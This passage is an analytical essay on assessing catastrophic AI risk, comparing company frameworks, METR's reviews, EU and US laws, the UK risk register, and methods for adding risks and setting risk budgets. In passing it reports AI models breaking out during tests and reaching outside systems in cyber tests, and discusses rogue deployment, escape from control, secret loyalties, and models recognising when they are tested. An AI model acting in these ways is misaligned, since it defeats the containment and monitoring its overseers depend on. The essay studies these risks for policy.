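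AI companies already face this choice. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report from November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. One option under debate is to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by outsiders, but the companies would still be using tools that nobody else could match or inspect.

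Patel (2026) argues for the opposite in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way. This would shrink the company's lead and let many more people find faults before it builds the next model. It would also give attackers the same access, so its value depends on how well the safeguards on a public model hold.

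Centralising development has a similar drawback. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies eventually run most of the largest training projects together. According to the paper, this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one, but rising costs are already leaving very few developers. If costs alone would reduce four projects to two, the assessor should count only the reduction from two to one as an effect of the proposal.

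A restriction can also fail to achieve its purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limiting downloadable models without offering a supervised alternative may make their use harder to see but not reduce the risk in proportion. For example, a university that loses access to an American model might switch to a foreign one that no regulator at home has examined. A possible compromise is graded access, which lets approved researchers and auditors study a model that the public can't download. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and much depends on whether anyone can hold the people in control to account and contest their decisions.

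Not every measure has this drawback. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests that changes to laws and institutions may often lower the risks of misuse and loss of control together. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, trace present and future harms to some of the same causes, including competitive pressure, weak accountability and the difficulty of making AI do what its designers intend. For example, they describe a US health system's algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending to estimate it. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. Independent audits might catch both this kind of error and a more capable system's attempts to escape control. A measure that helps with several sources of risk should get credit for all of them, so the assessment will undervalue it if each team counts only the benefit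 for its own source.

### Does concern about extinction crowd out other harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. If warnings about one source of risk make people care less about another, publishing a ranking could itself do harm.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments, mostly in the United States and partly in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also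 rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely throughout. In the first experiment, AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. The main sign that the headlines distracted participants from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

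This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people indifferent to present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about legislators, who have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

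*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines different versions of the claim about institutions. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment and worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily draw attention away from present harms. It gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives who resist regulation could cause such a distraction, but questions whether their influence comes from talk of extinction.

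A regulator can't spend the same salary on both a bias auditor and a specialist in loss of control. Whether work on present harms loses funding depends on whether warnings about extinction enlarge the regulator's budget or only divide it differently. If a regulator with $10 million for present harms receives another $5 million for extinction risk, it can still spend the full $10 million on present harms, but if its budget stays at $10 million and $3 million moves to extinction risk, funding for present harms falls by 30%. Researchers could look for such shifts in regulators' budgets, staff and hearings before and after major warnings, and compare the changes with those in countries where the warnings received little notice.

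## What companies and governments do in their own assessments

An assessor following the steps so far would estimate the risk from applications, from the power of AI's owners and from general-purpose systems for one endpoint, then calculate the total and compare it with a limit. None of the leading company frameworks, laws or national risk registers does all of this. Most judge each risk separately, and few consider the owners' power.

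### Company assessments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines four threat models, which describe types of catastrophe and how they could happen. They are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. The weapons belong under applications and misalignment under general-purpose systems. Automated research is mostly a risk factor, because AI that speeds up its own development leaves less time to make any system safe.

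Anthropic's assessment has no separate threat model for risks from the owners' power. The closest entry is "deliberately engineered misalignment", which could include a secret loyalty planted by an insider. Anthropic rates that risk as low.

Anthropic rates each threat model in words and does not combine the ratings. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent analysis, two of the four ratings worsened after February, though neither rose above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) connects this change with the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests. Anthropic kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer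 register improvements in its models.

Readers can't calculate a total risk from ratings such as "low". Four low risks could add up to as much as 0.4 per cent if "low" means up to 0.1 per cent, or 4 per cent if it means up to 1 per cent.

Anthropic supports the misalignment rating with eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Some of these lead Anthropic to conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", but several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. Suppose the probability of such misalignment starts at 30 per cent and each of four findings halves the odds. The probability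 falls to 2.6 per cent if the findings are independent. If they all rely on the same assumption, for example that models can't tell when someone is testing them, together they may halve the odds only once, leaving almost 18 per cent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

It is also unclear what a worse rating would oblige Anthropic to do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility. His point has some force, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But that flexibility means an outsider can't predict from a rating what Anthropic will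 do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets separate capability thresholds for each. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs such safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

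OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. It covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case could in principle address all of a system's risks together, but it would cover only one developer.

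The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of the levels, this triggers a response to that risk, regardless of the model's status on the others.

The thresholds would be easier to compare if companies said how much risk they accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such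 as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so their lists include no allowance for unlisted scenarios. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score only 54 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and several companies have changed their frameworks since.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

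In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's misalignment rating on behalf of METR. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

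If a risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it may rise quickly with the next model, even if alignment and safeguards are no worse. Someone who had attributed the low risk to good safeguards would not expect that rise.

METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. Anthropic had concluded that its models had not crossed its early warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE describes as progress at twice the pace it had before AI sped up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

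Outsiders cannot easily judge which assessment is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Greater access therefore gave METR a better basis for its judgment, but the public still lacks a comparable basis for checking it.

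People can also agree on a rating when the argument for it is unsound. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. An assessor who copies only the "low" rating from such a report leaves out the reviewer's doubts about whether the evidence supports it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of rogue deployment, in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers only this risk, leaving other sources of AI risk to other assessors. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at the time of its release. Regular assessments suit internal models better, since a company may use them for months without releasing them.

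### Laws and national registers

AI companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also have to look for other risks, and the code includes concentration of power among the examples to consider. This is more than the companies' own frameworks do, but a signatory can consider concentration of power and decide that its model poses no such risk, and it has a conflict of interest in making that decision.

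The Code comes closest to requiring a total. A signatory has to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether a model's overall systemic risk is too. The Code doesn't provide a formula for the overall decision. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define it. A signatory might therefore conclude that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is, even though several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

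California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost a company up to $1 million. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, an AI model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments, now closely resembles SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

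Both laws specify how large a harm must be, but neither sets a maximum acceptable probability. The single-incident rule also excludes slow and scattered harm, such as the pricing algorithm's $2 billion of small overcharges. It could miss a company gaining control of a government that depends on it, since this might never cause an incident.

National risk registers cover emergencies of all kinds. The 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each of almost 90 risks, from pandemics to attacks on infrastructure, and places them in a risk matrix without adding them up. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, communities or security, and analyses chronic risks in a separate publication. The register therefore includes AI's effect on cyberattacks or pandemics in the entries for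 those risks, and readers cannot tell how much AI contributes.

The register's method rates malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so the figures also can't be directly compared or added together. For example, a malicious risk of 2 per cent over two years is about 4.9 per cent over five if the annual risk stays constant.

| Assessment | Applications | Owners' power | General-purpose systems | Treatment of the total |
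|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | Chemical and biological weapons | No separate threat model | Misalignment, automated research | Separate ratings in words |
| OpenAI's two frameworks | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Not a separate category | Loss of control, self-improvement | Separate thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Not a separate category | Loss of control, automated research | Separate thresholds |
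| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | An example to consider | Loss of control | An overall judgment for each model, without a formula |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Weapons, cyberattacks, other crimes | Not covered | Evasion of control | None |
| UK National Risk Register | Part of other emergencies | Not a separate entry | Mainly a chronic risk, outside the register | None |

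### A report card for one AI system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues combine estimates using a method based on the techniques that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the assessor begins with four categories of "aspects": what the system can do, what it knows about particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. She considers how each aspect might be a bottleneck, how the aspects interact, and what could go wrong because the system is too competent or not competent enough.

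She then traces pathways from the system's characteristics to harm, and backwards from harm to the characteristics that would make it possible. For example, she might start with a biology model and ask what a criminal could do with it, then start with an epidemic and ask what the criminal would still need. Working in both directions makes it harder to overlook a pathway. She uses standard scales to put each risk in a band instead of giving an exact figure, and records her assumptions and doubts. The report card then combines the estimates across the categories.

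How much readers can learn from an aggregate depends on how the assessor forms it. In a hypothetical card, band B means a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, C means 0.1 to 1 per cent, and D means 1 to 10 per cent.

| Pathway | Band | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | C | 0.1–1% |
| Attack on a power grid | C | 0.1–1% |
| System escapes control | C | 0.1–1% |
| Financial collapse | B | 0.01–0.1% |
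| Secret loyalty leads to a coup | B | 0.01–0.1% |
| **Highest band** | **C** | **0.1–1%** |
| **Sum** | **C or D** | **0.32–3.2%** |

If the card shows the highest band, a minister will read that the risk is at most 1 per cent, although the total could be three times that. The highest band is still useful for identifying the worst risks.

The assessor should add up the risk from each pathway and use the list of aspects as a checklist for finding pathways. Adding up aspects can count the same scenario more than once. The virus needs biological knowledge, an ability to plan and access to a laboratory, so it is relevant to at least three aspects. If she wrote 0.5 per cent beside each of those three and added them, this one scenario would contribute 1.5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

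The method is more systematic than a list of favourite scenarios, and an assessor could apply it to any source of risk that acts through an AI system. But it starts with one system, and inspecting that system won't reveal its owner's intentions.

### Why separate limits are not enough

Suppose a regulator allows each of five sources a 1 per cent probability of causing a catastrophe before 2050, and one developer is just under the limit for each. It passes all five tests. If the sources are independent, the total is

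1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If no two of them cause a catastrophe in the same future, it is just under 5 per cent. Other developers add to this.

| Developers at the limit for all five sources | Smallest possible total | If all independent | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 39% | 50% |

Developers' risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and a flaw that undermines one company's safeguards may undermine another's. Adding the developers' probabilities can also overstate the risk of misuse. A terrorist who needs one capable model gains little from nine more, so the probability of an attack may hardly change after the first release. If so, the regulator should estimate the probability for all ten models together.

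Companies can exploit this overlap to make it look as if none of them is responsible for the risk. Suppose the first capable model raises the probability of an attack from 1 to 2 per cent, and any of nine others could have done the same. Each company can point to the others and say that its own model adds nothing, although together the ten models have doubled the risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. Anthropic gives both absolute and marginal risk, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so readers can see both the total risk and how much its own models add.

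In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for their safety practices. The grades don't measure the probability of catastrophe, but they are a reason not to assume that every developer is as careful as the companies with the best frameworks and the longest reports.

The regulator could keep the total risk from one developer with five sources to at most 1 per cent by setting each limit at 0.2 per cent. For ten such developers, the limit would be 0.02 per cent per source, or one in 5,000. Nobody can currently measure the risk of a novel catastrophe that precisely, so a strict limit might only lead companies to submit smaller numbers without reducing the risk.

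### Risk budgets

A risk budget starts with the total risk that someone is willing to accept and divides it among the sources. For example, a regulator with an overall limit of 1 per cent might allow 0.5 per cent for general-purpose systems, 0.3 for applications, 0.1 for owners' power and 0.1 for unlisted scenarios. The main advantage is that if every source stays within its share, the total can't exceed 1 per cent, regardless of how the sources depend on one another.

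Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal from November, apply the idea to a single AI system in use. They define risk as expected harm and divide it among the system's datasets, hardware and models:

R ≈ R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models)

Each component has a maximum allowable risk B, and the system as a whole has to satisfy

R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models) ≤ B(datasets) + B(hardware) + B(models)

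The CENTRY program would monitor the system's interactions with its surroundings, predict what should happen next, and use any mismatch as evidence about which component is at fault. It would then change how the system uses its data, computing power or models to bring the risk back within the budget. It would therefore measure risk continually, whereas most companies publish assessments every few months or when they release a model.

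In an invented example, the budget is ten expected deaths a year.

| Component | Budget | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3 | 2 |
| Hardware | 2 | 1 |
| Models | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** |

The system meets the condition because the total is within the budget, even though its models exceed their share. Allowing this may be sensible if one expected death is equally bad whatever its source and the estimates are equally reliable. But if the estimate for models is solid and the other two are guesses, the system passes only because of the guesses.

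The three components do not correspond to the three sources of AI risk in this assessment. A faulty dataset and a flawed model may both contribute to one wrongful arrest, and neither shows whether the owner is gaining power. Banerjee and Raju call their division a deliberately restricted first approximation. They do not claim that the components act independently or that behaviour alone can identify their effects, and they allow for further components, such as human oversight or interactions between AI systems. They prove that, under stated assumptions, the system stays within its budget. But the program never observes the true risk directly, and someone has to decide in advance how to measure harm. Ordinary behaviour would also reveal little about a system that behaves well until it can seize power.

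A national risk budget would have to be divided both among sources of risk and among developers. Giving every source an equal share would usually cost more than necessary. If reducing risk by a tenth of a percentage point costs $10 million for applications and $100 million for general-purpose systems, a regulator can reach the same total risk for less money by giving applications a smaller allowance and general-purpose systems a larger one.

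Dividing the budget among developers is politically harder. If existing companies receive the whole budget, a newcomer can't start without buying or inheriting a share, so a measure meant to limit risk would protect the companies that already hold power. If every newcomer gets a new share, the total grows. The regulator could keep some of the budget in reserve, but then existing companies would face stricter limits for the sake of competitors that may never exist.

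### The case for separate limits

A company can test each risk against its own limit without solving all these problems. Cybersecurity experts can check whether a model breaks into a hardened network, and biologists can check whether it helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. Neither group has to decide how many stolen bank accounts are as bad as one death. If a model crosses a threshold, the company knows which safeguard it needs, which it couldn't learn from a total risk of 1.3 per cent.

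Separate limits for each risk are also easier to enforce quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during cyber tests. The company could see that its containment had failed without estimating the risks from biological weapons or concentrated power. Waiting for a combined estimate would have delayed the decision and given people more numbers to dispute.

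The strongest reason to assess each risk separately is that good results in one area can't make up for a failure in another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover conversations with contractors. Stronger defenses against cyberattacks in those months would not have protected anyone from an epidemic, but they might have hidden the gap in an overall score.

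A single limit on the total also gives companies a reason to lower the estimate that is hardest for outsiders to check. Suppose a company estimates the risk from biological weapons at 0.9 per cent, based on extensive tests, and the risk from loss of control at 0.3 per cent, based on judgment. If the limit on the total is 1 per cent, the easiest way to comply is to argue that the risk from loss of control is only 0.1 per cent. If each risk had its own limit of 0.5 per cent, this argument would not help, because the estimate for biological weapons would still be over its limit.

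These are good reasons to keep separate limits, but they don't justify leaving out a total, since a regulator can require both. Suppose each of five sources has a ceiling of 0.5 per cent and the sum may not exceed 1 per cent. A developer with five risks of 0.4 per cent meets every separate limit but fails because they add up to 2 per cent. A developer with one risk of 0.6 per cent and four of 0.05 per cent meets the limit on the total, at 0.8 per cent, but fails because the largest risk is above its ceiling.

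Radiation protection in England and Wales already combines a limit on the total public dose with a lower one for each new source. The total limit is 1 millisievert a year from regulated activities, excluding medical treatment. The Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016 also set a maximum of 0.3 millisieverts for planning discharges from any one new source, so one plant can't use up the whole allowance. Doses are much easier to add than AI risks because they have a common unit and instruments can measure them. An AI regulator would have to work with ranges. If a company can say only that each of five risks is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, their total could be anything from 0.01 to 5 per cent. The company may meet a total limit of 1 per cent, but it hasn't shown that it does, and the regulator can ask it to narrow the widest range first.
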